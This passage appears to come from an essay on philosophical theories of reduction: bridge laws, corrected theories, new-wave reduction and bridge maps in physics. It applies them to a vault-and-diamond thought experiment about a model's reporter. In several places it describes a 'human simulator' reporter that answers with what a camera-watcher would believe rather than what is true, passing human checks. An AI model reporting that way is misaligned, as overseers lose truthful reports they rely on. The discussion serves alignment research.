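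Finally, there must be a "strong analogy" between $T_R$ and $T_R^*$. The two laws of falling bodies clearly meet this condition, because under both a cannonball and a pebble fall alike, and over short drops the distance fallen is almost exactly proportional to the square of the time.

Schaffner's own example from genetics is less clear. Endicott recounts in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* that until the late 1950s, geneticists typically defined a gene in three ways: as the smallest piece of a chromosome that could mutate, as the smallest piece that could recombine with its partner chromosome, and as the piece responsible for a unit of character. They then discovered that the pieces of DNA that mutate or recombine are shorter than the ones responsible for characters. In the 1960s they began to call these pieces mutons, recons and cistrons, and only the cistron plays roughly the role of Mendel's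 gene. Molecular biology therefore yields a revised genetics with three concepts in place of one. A reporter with a molecular model of an organism would have to ask which of the three a person meant by "gene", or assume the cistron and say so.

Schaffner's scheme accepts Feyerabend's point that $T_R$ and $T_B$ contradict each other, and that $T_R$ therefore cannot be deduced from $T_B$. The corrected theory $T_R^*$ does follow from $T_B$, so it is consistent with $T_B$, and it resembles $T_R$. The reduction of $T_R$ now depends on this resemblance as well as on deduction.

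### Dropping the old theory

Some old theories resemble nothing that follows from their successors. To cover such cases, Schaffner extended his scheme in 1977, and again in 1993, into the general reduction-replacement model. The model is a continuum from strong analogies, where scientists keep the things that $T_R$ describes, to weak ones, where they replace them. Even in a replacement, $T_B$ must account for the experimental results associated with $T_R$, which Schaffner called the theory's experimental arena, better than $T_R$ did.

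The case of phlogiston shows what this requires. Chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why a candle under a jar goes out (the air becomes saturated with phlogiston) and why heating an ore with charcoal produces metal (the charcoal passes its phlogiston to the ore). Oxygen chemistry explains both results, because burning uses up oxygen and charcoal removes oxygen from the ore. It also explains why metals gain weight when they burn, which is awkward if burning means losing phlogiston. The experimental results all still hold under the new theory, but nothing in it corresponds to phlogiston.

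This lets a reporter reject a word and still convey the observations that made the concept seem useful, instead of staying silent. If someone asks how much phlogiston is left in the candle, the reporter can reply that there is no such substance and that the flame will go out in about forty seconds.

Endicott thinks the continuum leaves out an option, because Schaffner and the philosophers who followed him assumed that every part of an old theory is either reduced or replaced. Money is a plausible counterexample, since it matches no single physical kind but nobody proposes to abandon the concept. Endicott calls the missing option "reception", a partial reduction that identifies particular cases one by one and leaves the general kind unreduced. A reporter could handle payments this way, by working out which event in each scene was the payment. Engineers would then have no general rule to inspect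 and would have to check the reporter's answers case by case.

### Is "strong analogy" defined?

Schaffner called the relation between $T_R$ and $T_R^*$ informal and gave no method for getting from one to the other. According to Winther, the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar concluded that such a relation could not support a purely formal model of reduction. David Hull, a philosopher of biology, doubted that similarity of content could settle whether two theories are versions of the same theory, because scientific content changes too quickly and too unevenly. Some also suspect that philosophers choose the corrected theory to get the result they want. *Babies Bathwater and Derivational Reduction* (1978) complains about "concocting 'corrected versions'" of theories, which makes reduction look like an armchair exercise of little interest to working scientists.

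Schaffner partly answered that last complaint. *Informal Aspects of Theory Reduction* quotes him describing his model as "an ideal standard for accomplished reductions". He also said that it did not characterise the research programmes of molecular biologists. The model can be used to assess a finished translation, but it won't help anyone find one.

Winther's own objection is that the conditions pull against each other. A one-to-one match between the terms of $T_R^*$ and $T_B$ requires those two theories to be close, and a strong analogy requires $T_R^*$ and $T_R$ to be close. Yet a reduction is interesting only when $T_B$ and $T_R$ are conceptually far apart. If there were a measure of conceptual distance $d$ that behaved like ordinary distance, it would satisfy

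$$d(T_B, T_R) \le d(T_B, T_R^*) + d(T_R^*, T_R),$$

and two short steps could not cover a long journey. Winther considers denying that the theories are far apart, loosening the analogy and loosening the deduction, and thinks that none of these works in general. He allows that some pairs of theories may lie at a suitable middle distance, but expects them to be rare, and adds that nobody can settle the matter without an actual measure.

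The gas law suggests that the inequality is misleading. Mechanics has no term for temperature, so $T_B$ and $T_R$ look far apart, yet the derivation in the previous section ends in the Boyle–Charles law itself, so $T_R^*$ is $T_R$. A bridge law can connect very different vocabularies while keeping a one-to-one match. Winther makes a stronger point, arguing that a neat bridge law hides its complexity in unstated bridge laws, in the initial conditions or in the step from $T_R$ to $T_R^*$. His example comes from genetics, where a version of a gene is dominant if one copy is enough to produce its effect. Schaffner linked dominance to a molecular description that mentions only DNA sequences, the amino-acid sequences they produce and the causal relations among them. Critics replied that he had assumed away other causes and background conditions. A neat rule for finding the diamond among machine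 variables needs the same check, because it may be neat only as a result of somebody leaving out the awkward scenes or narrowing what "diamond" covers until the rule worked.

### The generalized Nagel–Schaffner model

Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend a version of Schaffner's scheme that they call the generalized Nagel–Schaffner model. Tešić (2017), in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, sets out its three steps:

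1. Add assumptions about the case at hand to $T_B$ and derive a special version of it, $T_B^*$.
2. Use bridge laws to replace terms in $T_B^*$, which gives $T_R^*$.
3. Show that each law in $T_R^*$ is strongly analogous to the matching law in $T_R$.

In the gas derivation, $T_B^*$ is the equation for pressure and volume before the bridge law introduces temperature. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues require that $T_R$ not follow from the added assumptions alone, and that those assumptions use concepts that belong to $T_B$. They also accept partial reductions, in which only some of the old laws are derived.

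They answer the complaint about vagueness with two constraints. $T_R^*$ must share all its essential terms with $T_R$, and it must fit the evidence at least as well. Galileo's law passes, while phlogiston theory fails because no law of oxygen chemistry contains the term "phlogiston". Both results are right, but someone still has to decide which terms are essential.

The constraints are also easier to satisfy than they look. Suppose a "corrected" theory of the vault uses "the diamond" to refer to the diamond-shaped patch on the camera's picture. This theory keeps the word and fits the footage better than ordinary beliefs about diamonds do. If a thief swaps in a good fake, ordinary beliefs lead to wrong predictions about what the camera will show, while the patch theory is never wrong about footage. It fails only when the evidence includes something else, such as a scratch test or a jeweller's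 report. Keeping the word "diamond" therefore doesn't protect the concept, and requiring the corrected theory to fit the evidence at least as well protects it only if people choose broad enough evidence.

### Evidence that passes between theories

On the generalized model, the main reasons to reduce one theory to another are consistency and confirmation. If $T_R^*$ follows from $T_B$ and the bridge laws, and those premises don't contradict each other, then $T_R^*$ is consistent with them. Evidence for either theory should also support the other. Explanation and a simpler list of what exists are welcome but secondary.

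Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Confirmation and Reduction*, work out the second idea with probabilities that stand for degrees of belief. Evidence confirms a theory if it raises that theory's probability. They treat the two theories as independent before the reduction, so an experiment that bears only on molecules leaves the probability of the gas law unchanged. After the reduction, $T_R$ depends on $T_B$ through $T_B^*$ and $T_R^*$, so evidence for either theory also supports the other.

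Their original version took the bridge law for granted. $T_R^*$ was certain if $T_B^*$ was true and impossible if it was false. Tešić points out that $T_B^*$ then follows from $T_R^*$ as well, so reduction would run both ways and the two would always be equally probable. He repairs this by giving the bridge law a probability of its own, $b$. If the bridge law and $T_B^*$ are both true, $T_R^*$ is certain. Otherwise it has some low probability $a$ of being true anyway. If a piece of evidence raises the probability of $T_B$ by $\Delta_B$, his result can be rearranged to give the rise in the probability of $T_R$:

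$$\Delta_R = \Delta_B \times u \times b(1-a) \times v .$$

Here $u$ is how much more probable $T_B^*$ is when $T_B$ is true than when it is false, and $v$ is how much more probable $T_R$ is when $T_R^*$ is true than when it is false. The factor $v$ expresses "strong analogy" as a number, but someone still has to supply its value.

Tešić uses $b = 0.7$ and $a = 0.1$ as plausible values. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are both 0.7. If new evidence raises the probability of $T_B$ by 12.3 points, from 80% to about 92%, the probability of $T_R$ rises by about 3.8 points. With $b$ at 0.2, it would rise by about one point. Evidence for $T_R$ also supports $T_B$, and the support passed in either direction adds to whatever direct evidence each theory already had. Ricci describes something similar, where physicists extend to a new theory some of their confidence in the old, well-tested theory it recovers.

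Feyerabend's objection also applies to this analysis. Galileo's law, read as an exact claim, is incompatible with its corrected version, so if $T_R^*$ is true, $T_R$ is false. That makes $v$ zero or negative, and evidence for Newton's theory would count against Galileo's law. The gas law avoids this problem because its $T_R^*$ and $T_R$ are the same. For Galileo's law, the formula gives sensible results only if we read $T_R$ as the claim that the old law is accurate enough over a specified range.

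For a reporter, $T_B$ is the predictor's model of the vault, $T_R$ is the human description of it, and $b$ is the probability that the reporter has connected the word "diamond" to the right machine variable. With Tešić's values, even someone certain that the predictor's model is correct should give the corrected human description a probability of only $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 73%. Better predictions of footage can't raise that maximum, because in his network the predictor's record is independent of the bridge law until there is evidence about the human description. Without such evidence, even a run of perfect predictions leaves $b$ at 0.7.

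Answers that people have checked raise $b$, but they don't favour the direct translator's link over the human simulator's, because the two reporters agree in every scene where people judge correctly. Opening the vault to check in just one scene where the camera shows a diamond but the direct translator answers "No" would shift the odds between them a great deal.

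## The range from retention to elimination: Churchland, Hooker and Bickle

Schaffner let the corrected theory, $T_R^*$, borrow words from the old one. Around 1980 the philosophers Paul Churchland and Clifford Hooker proposed a stricter model, in which $T_R^*$ uses only words from $T_B$. John Bickle, who developed their model in the 1990s, called it the "new wave". All three wanted to know whether neuroscience would explain beliefs and pains or show that they don't exist, so they needed a model of reduction that allowed either outcome.

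### Deduction first, pairing afterwards

Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, divides a reduction into two stages. Scientists begin by working entirely inside $T_B$. They add limiting assumptions, such as that the planets weigh almost nothing compared with the Sun, and deduce a set of laws that can do the old theory's work. Churchland calls this set an image of the old theory. Suppose it contains two laws:

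$$\forall x\,(Ax \rightarrow Bx), \qquad \forall x\,((Bx \land Cx) \rightarrow Dx).$$

Only then do they turn to $T_R$ and look for laws of the same form. If $T_R$ contains

$$\forall x\,(Jx \rightarrow Kx), \qquad \forall x\,((Kx \land Lx) \rightarrow Mx),$$

they can write down the pairs $\langle A,J\rangle$, $\langle B,K\rangle$, $\langle C,L\rangle$ and $\langle D,M\rangle$. Anyone who replaces the left member of each pair with the right one turns the image into the old theory.

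In the gas law example, Churchland's $T_R^*$ is the purely mechanical equation $pV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\bar{E}$, and the deduction ends there. The pairing then matches $\tfrac{2}{3}\bar{E}$ with $kT$, and substituting $kT$ gives the Boyle–Charles law. The algebra is the same as Nagel's, but Nagel needed the link between energy and temperature as a premise, while Churchland needs only a rule for substitution.

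The weaker link matters when the old theory describes things that don't exist. Many scientists of the late eighteenth century thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric. Let $F$ mean "contains caloric at a certain pressure" and $P$ mean "has a certain mean molecular energy". Nothing contains caloric, so the bridge law $\forall x\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Px)$ is false if anything has that energy. The pair $\langle P,F\rangle$ can't be false because it isn't a statement. Churchland makes the same point about mass. For an airliner moving at 250 metres per second, the mass defined in older relativity textbooks differs from Newton's by less than one part in a trillion, but unlike Newton's it depends on who is measuring. Churchland concludes that the two masses are not identical at any speed, although Newtonian mechanics is a standard example of a successfully reduced theory.

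He also rejects the demand that $T_B$ entail the old concepts themselves. Many other sets of concepts would have served people about as well, and it is a historical accident that they use the ones they do. To entail our concept of warmth, molecular theory would have to do "predictive cultural anthropology." $T_B$ only has to supply a property that behaves more or less as warmth was supposed to behave.

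This separates the two reporters in the vault example. A predictor that models the people watching the camera may well contain variables for what those people would say, which are a kind of cultural anthropology. The human simulator answers from those variables, while the direct translator needs variables that behave as diamonds do.

### Identity as a conclusion

For Churchland, a statement such as "visible light is electromagnetic waves between 0.35 and 0.75 micrometres long" comes at the end of a reduction. Scientists justify it by showing that the reduction is smooth, meaning that the limiting assumptions are not wildly unrealistic and all or most of the old theory's principles have close counterparts in the image. A reduction that does badly on these points is bumpy, and most reductions fall somewhere in between.

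The argument from a smooth reduction to identity is an inference to the best explanation. Two theories describe the same events, and the laws of one parallel the laws of the other. If warmth and molecular energy are one property, we should expect this parallel, since both theories describe that property, one in more depth. Otherwise, the parallel needs some other explanation.

Churchland then says when a property $F$ of the old theory reduces to a property $G$ of the new one. Three things must hold:

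1. $T_B$ reduces $T_R$.
2. The reduction pairs $F$ with $G$.
3. The reduction is smooth enough to sustain the ontology of $T_R$, and with it the claim that being $F$ is being $G$.

Whether a property is retained or eliminated depends almost entirely on how smooth the reduction is, and Churchland sets no threshold for smoothness. He does explain it as a requirement that the causal powers $T_R$ ascribes to $F$ be a subset of those $T_B$ ascribes to $G$. Read strictly, this is too demanding. Under the Boyle–Charles law, doubling the temperature of a gas at fixed volume doubles its pressure, but in compressed carbon dioxide, doubling the molecular energy slightly more than doubles the pressure. The powers match only roughly, so Churchland still needs a threshold for how rough the match can be.

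A more serious gap is that Churchland assumes the two theories are about the same things, which is reasonable when both are about gases. Parallel laws are evidence of identity only if this assumption is true. Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, recalls Schaffner's objection to an earlier account of reduction. The theory of heat and the theory of moving fluids can have the same formal structure, but nobody would say that one reduces to the other.

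It is less reasonable with a predictor. The human simulator's variable represents what a person watching the camera would believe about the diamond, not what is on the pedestal, yet it passes the smoothness test on ordinary scenes. Engineers would have to establish separately whether the variable describes the watcher's beliefs or the pedestal, for example by changing what the watcher sees while leaving the vault alone.

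Churchland also has a category for old properties that have no counterpart in $T_B$. A property is emergent, relative to $T_B$, if it is definitely real and occurs together with something that $T_B$ describes, but $T_B$ can't define a property with all its causal powers. He treats this as a sign that $T_B$ has limited resources. For instance, a predictor that learned only to forecast footage may have no variable for who owns the diamond, even though somebody owns it. A reporter that found no match for "owner" should report that the predictor doesn't track ownership, not that the diamond has no owner.

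### Four cases on Bickle's range

Hooker's 1981 definition, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has one build the image inside $T_B$ and then argue that its resemblance to $T_R$ warrants a claim of reduction. Resemblance comes in degrees, so reduction does too.

Bickle made this into a range, first in a 1992 paper and then in a diagram in his 1998 book. At the retentive end, the image has exactly the same form as $T_R$, and scientists can derive it without any false assumptions. At the opposite end, it resembles $T_R$ only weakly, and the derivation relies on assumptions that are far from true. He drew a second range beside it for the old theory's ontology, running from identity through revision to elimination. He held that, roughly, the more a reduction corrects a theory, the less of its ontology survives. The diagram has the wave theory of light at the retentive end and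 phlogiston at the opposite end, with Kepler's laws and thermodynamics between them.

Light belongs at the smooth end because Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism yields an image of the old optics without false assumptions. In empty space, his equations allow electric and magnetic fields to travel together as waves, at a speed of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0 \varepsilon_0}} = 2.998 \times 10^{8}\ \text{metres per second}.$$

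Physicists can find the two constants, $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$, by experimenting on charges and currents, without measuring any light, and the wave speed calculated from them is the speed of light. Maxwell's waves also add together where they meet, which produces bright and dark bands, and they vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, which explains why two crossed polarising filters block a beam. The wave theory of light had laws for all of this, and pairing "light" with "electromagnetic wave of a visible length" recovers them almost word for word.

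Even in this case, physicists gave up part of the old theory. Nineteenth-century wave theorists thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that filled all space. Physicists later dropped the ether but kept light. To call the case perfectly smooth, we have to decide that the ether was not central to the old theory. Churchland's criterion allows this, since it asks for counterparts to "all or most" of the principles, but someone still has to judge whether enough of them have counterparts.

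Genes belong somewhere in the middle of this range. Mendel's law that a parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene has a close molecular counterpart in the separation of paired chromosomes when egg and sperm cells form. His law that different genes are passed on independently is retained with a restriction, since it holds for genes on different chromosomes but fails for genes close together on the same one.

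The concept of the gene changed more than the laws did. It was split into mutons, recons and cistrons. Bickle points out that Mendelian geneticists had also treated the gene as a simple unit, while the reduction links that unit to sequences of molecules together with the processes by which cells read them and build an organism's traits. He concludes that Mendelian genes do not remain after the reduction, at least not in the way that planets remain in Newton's astronomy. Geneticists still talk about genes, but they changed what the word covers.

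Caloric is the awkward case, a supposed fluid that bodies exchange but that nothing creates or destroys. If a kilogram of water at 80 °C is mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C, the mixture settles at 50 °C, as though 126 kilojoules' worth of the fluid had passed from the hot water to the cold. Modern physics predicts the same temperature because energy is conserved, so in this experiment "caloric" pairs well with thermal energy.

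The pairing of caloric with energy fails in a steam engine. Sadi Carnot, the French engineer who founded the theory of heat engines in 1824, thought that caloric drives an engine by passing from hot to cold, as falling water drives a mill, and that none of it is lost on the way. But an ideal engine that takes 400 joules from a boiler at 400 kelvin gives only 300 joules to a condenser at 300 kelvin, and the other 100 joules come out as work. The boiler loses one joule per kelvin of entropy and the condenser gains one, so entropy passes through the engine without loss, as Carnot thought caloric did. In the mixing experiment, however, the water's entropy rises by about 36 joules per kelvin, so energy is the better match for caloric there. Neither energy nor entropy is a fluid, which caloric was supposed to be.

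Churchland thinks the fluid theory of heat still gets a "moderately impressive" reduction, while Bickle lists caloric with phlogiston among things that do not exist. Both judgements seem right, and they show that the match between Bickle's two ranges is only rough. Temperature also needed correction, but physicists kept it, partly because nobody had to think of it as a substance. They couldn't keep caloric without denying the main thing people believed about it. A human word might fail similarly in a predictor if one machine variable fits it in most scenes and another fits it in the rest.

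We can carry out Churchland's substitution sentence by sentence for phlogiston theory. Many metals leave a powder, or calx, when they burn. We pair "gives off phlogiston" with "combines with oxygen", "takes up phlogiston" with "loses oxygen", and "phlogisticated air" with "air that has lost its oxygen".

| Phlogiston chemistry | After substitution | In oxygen chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Things that burn in air give off phlogiston. | Things that burn in air combine with oxygen. | True |
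| A flame goes out in phlogisticated air. | A flame goes out in air that has lost its oxygen. | True |
| When charcoal turns a calx into metal, the charcoal gives off phlogiston and the calx takes it up. | The charcoal combines with oxygen and the calx loses it. | True |
| A rusting metal gives off phlogiston. | A rusting metal combines with oxygen. | True |
| Whatever gives off phlogiston gets lighter. | Whatever combines with oxygen gets lighter. | False: 100 grams of magnesium become about 166 grams of calx |
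| A metal is a compound of its calx and phlogiston. | No substitution available | False: the calx is the compound |
| Phlogiston is a substance. | No substitution available | False |

The translation preserves the statements about when things burn and what burning does to their surroundings. It doesn't preserve those about phlogiston itself, because the pairs translate whole phrases and none of them translates the noun. Oxygen can't be the counterpart of phlogiston because it moves in the opposite direction, and a lack of oxygen can't be either because no one could collect it in a jar.

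Some eighteenth-century chemists, including Richard Kirwan, thought that phlogiston was the gas we now call hydrogen. On this pairing, phlogiston is a substance, and a calx heated in it can turn into metal while the gas disappears, as Joseph Priestley had observed with lead. But "burning charcoal gives off phlogiston" is false, because good charcoal contains very little hydrogen and doesn't release it as a gas when it burns. Each pairing makes true some statements that the other makes false, but neither makes enough of them true to support an identity.

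Bickle's diagram also shows the loss of phlogiston as something that never happens. The table allows a more charitable reading, in which this loss happens all the time but chemists described it wrongly. A reporter that had to say whether a candle was giving off phlogiston would have to choose between these readings. Answering "yes" would give the questioner correct expectations about the candle but confirm a false belief about what leaves it.

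### Endicott's objections

Endicott argued in 1998 that the new wave mostly repeated Schaffner's model. The only new element is the ban on old vocabulary, which Endicott thinks is a mistake.

Endicott's example is the term "cistron". Biologists arrived at this supposedly molecular term by looking in DNA for something that does the job of Mendel's gene. Sciences at neighbouring levels constantly influence each other like this, so an image's terms are already hybrids by the time it is constructed. A defender could answer that the history doesn't matter if chemists can now define "cistron" in chemical terms. Endicott replies that on many theories of meaning, a word's history helps determine what it means.

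We don't need to settle that dispute in the philosophy of language, because a weaker point is enough to cause trouble. Fazekas (2009), in *Reconsidering the Role of Bridge Laws In Inter-Theoretical Reductions*, argues that without principles connecting the two theories, nobody could recognise a deduced structure as an image of the old theory. A function that computes "where the diamond is" may contain only the predictor's variables, but nobody would pick it out from the countless other functions of those variables without already having diamonds in mind and a rough idea of how they show up in the variables. This is compatible with Churchland's order of justification, because a tentative link can guide the search and the smoothness of the result can then justify asserting the identity.

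Endicott's main argument concerns the smooth end of the range. If a reduction is smooth enough to show that being $F$ is being $G$, that identity implies a Nagelian bridge law, so any objection to such laws, including multiple realization, also applies to the new wave. If no single physical state corresponds to pain, pain can't sit at the smooth end, and every other position on the range involves some degree of replacement. Endicott thinks that we then have to choose between giving up the reduction of psychology and giving up psychological kinds.

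Bickle claimed in 1992 that this sort of reduction "nowhere requires bridge laws". In correspondence with Endicott, he explained that the reduction itself consists only of constructing and deducing the image. Pairing the image with the old theory, and drawing any conclusions about what exists, come afterwards. Endicott considers this defence evasive because it saves the claim by narrowing what counts as the reduction. Bickle is right that an objection to the identity doesn't undermine the deduction. But the deduction alone doesn't establish whether pains exist, and a reporter that had only the deduction could not yet answer a question about diamonds.

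Bickle also had a more technical reply. He began treating theories as sets of mathematical structures instead of sets of sentences, which left no sentences to serve as bridge laws. Several kinds of structure in $T_B$ may then correspond to one in $T_R$, so he argues that multiple realization is no barrier to reduction. Endicott answers that scientists still use sentences to describe the structures, and that any claim of identity brings the bridge laws back. In *Post-structuralist angst* (2001) he adds that structures are not vocabulary, so a model built from them seems to lose the ban on old words that had set the new wave apart.

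The many-to-one link raises a problem that matters more directly for translation. If pain has several realizers, it can't be identical with all of them. Bickle's link still holds, but it no longer supports the identity that a smooth reduction was supposed to justify. He seems to accept this, since Endicott quotes him as concluding that in such cases the higher-level words "fail to denote". "Pain" as a general term would then refer to nothing, like "phlogiston".

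By 2012 Bickle had stopped explaining reduction in neuroscience through relations between theories. He now thinks that molecular neuroscientists reduce a mental capacity by intervening on molecules in an animal's neurons and tracking how its behaviour changes. He takes seriously the philosopher William Bechtel's doubt that biologists ever have a theory complete enough to yield the required image. Engineers who study a predictor are better placed in this respect, because they can run it under any conditions they like, including ones that would never otherwise occur.

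Churchland's own claims are also in tension. He says a successful reduction shows that the new theory can displace the old one "wholesale", without significant loss. Endicott objects that if every reduction shows this, there is no range from retention to replacement, only replacement. Churchland had allowed in 1979 that people may keep the old theory because it is familiar and convenient. That would make the survival of optics a matter of habit, but Endicott argues that in smooth cases the old theory's objects survive, so replacing the theory only changes labels. He adds that real replacements are seldom wholesale either, since Copernicus kept Ptolemy's heavenly bodies and much of his machinery.

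Much of the conflict goes away if we distinguish theories from the things they describe. Maxwell's theory could completely replace the old optics, and light would still exist. Churchland more ambitiously hopes that people will learn to perceive in the new theory's terms, much as a trained wine taster notices tannin and fructose where others just taste red wine. In the vault example, people would learn the predictor's vocabulary instead of having it translated into their own. But they would still care whether the diamond was there, so they would need to know which statements in the new vocabulary meant that it was.

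### Reduction, reception and replacement

In his later paper, Endicott traces the trouble to an assumption that Schaffner and the new wave share, that similarity determines a theory's place on the range. Economics resembles nothing that anyone could derive from physics, so by this standard it should be eliminated, as phlogiston theory was. Endicott calls this "surely the wrong result" and instead ranks theories by how they connect to $T_B$.

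A theory is reduced if its properties are identical with properties in $T_B$, perhaps after some correction. It is replaced if hardly any of its terms, general or particular, connect to $T_B$. Reception, his case-by-case reduction, falls between the two and suits concepts such as money. In such cases, what happens at the level of $T_B$ still determines the old theory's properties, though they are not identical with any in $T_B$.

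Hooker and Bickle also speak of reducing particular cases, but on Endicott's reading they keep only the lower-level property. An octopus in pain would then have a certain neural state, but no further property, pain, that it shares with a person. On Endicott's own account, the same event has both properties. This is closer to how people use most of their words, and it means the reporter doesn't have to reject a question about money or pain merely because the concept has many realizers.

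It does require that the particular cases can be found, which Endicott admits is not guaranteed. One of his examples is the economic cost for the energy company Enron from 1997 to 2000, which no physicist would pick out as a single item. Another comes from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who collected models of the mind in which no separate component underlies a given belief, because many beliefs share the same stretch of computation. If a predictor stores information this way, it may have no single place that corresponds to a particular payment or robber.

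Endicott suggests that researchers at neighbouring levels adjust their theories to each other until they find a mechanism that plays the right role. He illustrates this with Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 hypothesis that rhythmic firing at 40 to 70 cycles per second in the human cortex is the mechanism of visual awareness. If the firing plays the role that defines awareness, anything with the firing is aware. The reverse doesn't follow, and Endicott expects that other mechanisms could produce awareness too. A reporter with links of this kind could justify a "Yes" whenever it found a mechanism it knew, but finding none would not justify a "No", because the concept might be realized by a mechanism nobody had identified.

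## Measuring how close the corrected theory comes

Schaffner, Churchland and Bickle all hold that what happens to an old concept depends on how closely the corrected theory, $T_R^*$, resembles the old one, but "strong analogy" and "smooth" are not numerical measures. In physics we can often measure the resemblance, because both theories usually predict quantities and we can subtract one prediction from the other.

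### Error, bound and domain

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has momentum $mv$. In special relativity its momentum is $\gamma m v$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

and $c$ is the speed of light. Here $m$ is the mass in its modern sense, which doesn't depend on speed. Measured against the Newtonian value, the error is $\gamma - 1$, which is close to $v^2/2c^2$ for slow bodies. The same comparison for kinetic energy sets Newton's $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ against $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$.

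| Speed | Error in momentum | Error in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/s | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| a tenth of light speed | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| 0.866 of light speed | 100% | 167% |

Even these percentages depend on which theory's value the error is divided by. At 0.866 of light speed, the relativistic momentum is twice the Newtonian one, so the error is 100% of the Newtonian value but 50% of the relativistic value.

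An error bound is the largest error that somebody will accept, and the domain of validity is the range of conditions in which the error stays within the bound. If the bound on momentum is $\varepsilon$, Newton's formula is valid up to the speed

$$v = c\,\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}} .$$

An error bound of 1% gives a maximum speed of about 42,000 km/s, and a bound of one part in a million gives about 424 km/s. The speed at which Newton's mechanics stops working therefore depends on how much error we accept, and in which quantity. At a tenth of light speed, the Newtonian formula for momentum meets a bound of 0.6%, but the one for kinetic energy doesn't.

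### What a limit leaves out

Physicists often express the relation between the two theories as a limit. The error shrinks towards zero as $v/c$ does, so Newton's formula meets any error bound, however strict, at low enough speeds. The philosopher Thomas Nickles distinguished this idea from Nagel's in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one, while physicists say the new one reduces to the old in some limit.

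A limit doesn't determine how large the error is at any particular speed. If the error were $v/c$ instead of roughly $v^2/2c^2$, the limit would be the same, but the error at 10 km/s would be about 60,000 times larger.

It is also hard to say exactly what should go to zero. Textbooks often let the speed of light go to infinity, but that speed is a constant. Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, points out that letting all speeds go to zero is no better, because the result is strictly a theory in which nothing moves. Physicists must mean that Newton's mechanics approximates relativity when the relevant speeds are small compared with $c$. Rosaler then shows that the relevant speeds are hard to list.

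Suppose two people walk past each other at a relative speed of 5 miles per hour. According to relativity, they disagree slightly about which distant events are happening now, and the disagreement grows with distance as $vx/c^2$. For events in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, it is nearly a week. A small $v/c$ isn't enough to keep the disagreement small, so we have to restrict the distance as well.

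A different problem arises when tiny effects add up over many particles. The electrons in a wire drift at well under a metre per second, and the relativistic effect on any one of them is minute. But in the frame of electrons drifting in one wire, the positive and negative charges in a neighbouring wire move at different speeds. Relativity shortens the spacing of the two sets of charges by different amounts, so the neighbouring wire has a net charge and exerts an electric force. In the laboratory's frame there is no such electric force, and physicists describe the attraction between the wires as magnetic. Newton's rules for changing frames therefore predict no electric force in the electrons' frame either, but with some $10^{23}$ electrons, the force is easy to detect.

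In optics, the state of the system matters too. Light behaves like rays when its wavelength is tiny compared with the objects it meets, and many physicists call ray optics the short-wavelength limit of wave optics. But Rosaler points out that a standing wave in a metal cavity remains a standing wave however short its wavelength becomes. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes that wave optics doesn't reduce to ray optics by taking a limit, and that quantum mechanics doesn't reduce to classical mechanics this way either, though he accepts that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics. Rosaler thinks the problem is the definition of reduction. For him, reduction means that the newer theory covers everything the older one got right, and taking a limit is one way to show this.

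### Rosaler's bridge maps

Rosaler's own account compares two models of the same physical system. Each model has a set of possible states and a rule for how states change over time. Let $D_l(t;x)$ be the state that the detailed, low-level model reaches after time $t$ if it starts at $x$, and define $D_h$ in the same way for the high-level model. A bridge map $B$ turns each low-level state into a high-level one. For a ball, the low-level state might list the position and momentum of every atom, and $B$ would use these to calculate the position and momentum of the ball's centre of mass.

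There are now two ways to predict the ball's future. We can run the atomic model for a time $t$ and then apply $B$, or we can apply $B$ first and run the simple model of a ball. Reduction requires the two results to stay close together. In Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, the condition is

$$\bigl|\,B(D_l(t;x)) - D_h(t;B(x))\,\bigr| < 2\delta \qquad \text{for } 0 \le t < \tau .$$

It has to hold for every starting state $x$ in some set $d$. The margin $\delta$ is how closely the high-level model tracks the real system, and $\tau$ is how long it does so. The factor of two is there because two predictions each within $\delta$ of the truth can lie on opposite sides of it.

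Newtonian and relativistic mechanics provide an easy case, since both describe a particle by its position and momentum and $B$ can leave these unchanged. Suppose a constant force of ten newtons per kilogram pushes a probe from rest. If $a$ is the force divided by the mass, the Newtonian position exceeds the relativistic one by about $a^3t^4/8c^2$. After an hour the probe has covered 64,800 kilometres and the two positions differ by 23 centimetres. After a day they differ by about 77 kilometres, or two millionths of the distance covered. If the permitted gap is one metre, the condition holds for about 86 minutes.

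The quantum case needs a real translation because a quantum state is a wave rather than a pair of numbers. Rosaler's map sends the wave to its average position and momentum. These averages approximately obey Newton's laws as long as the wave stays narrow compared with the distance over which the forces vary. So $d$ is the set of narrow waves and $\tau$ is the time before they spread too far, which is longer for heavier particles.

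In this account, we fix the margin, the time and the starting states, then check whether the two models agree within those limits. Rosaler (2015), in *Interpretation Neutrality in the Classical Domain of Quantum Theory*, allows some flexibility in choosing the margin but says that the choice is limited by how well the old model fits the real system. For example, classical mechanics can predict the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion only for a limited time, so a quantum model of Hyperion has to reproduce the classical path only for that long. Outside the old model's range of success, the two models may differ by any amount. Mathematics alone therefore can't establish a reduction, because finding out where the old model works requires observation.

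If $B$ could be any function, almost any two models would meet the condition, because $B$ could use the time to return the right high-level state for each moment. Rosaler therefore forbids $B$ to depend explicitly on time. He also requires it to respect the high-level model's symmetries, so that rotating a whole set-up, for instance, corresponds to some symmetry of the low-level model too. He presents these as necessary conditions and leaves open whether some trivial map could still satisfy them. This gap matters more for AI than for physics because a trained reporter is a very flexible bridge map.

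### Bickle's blurs

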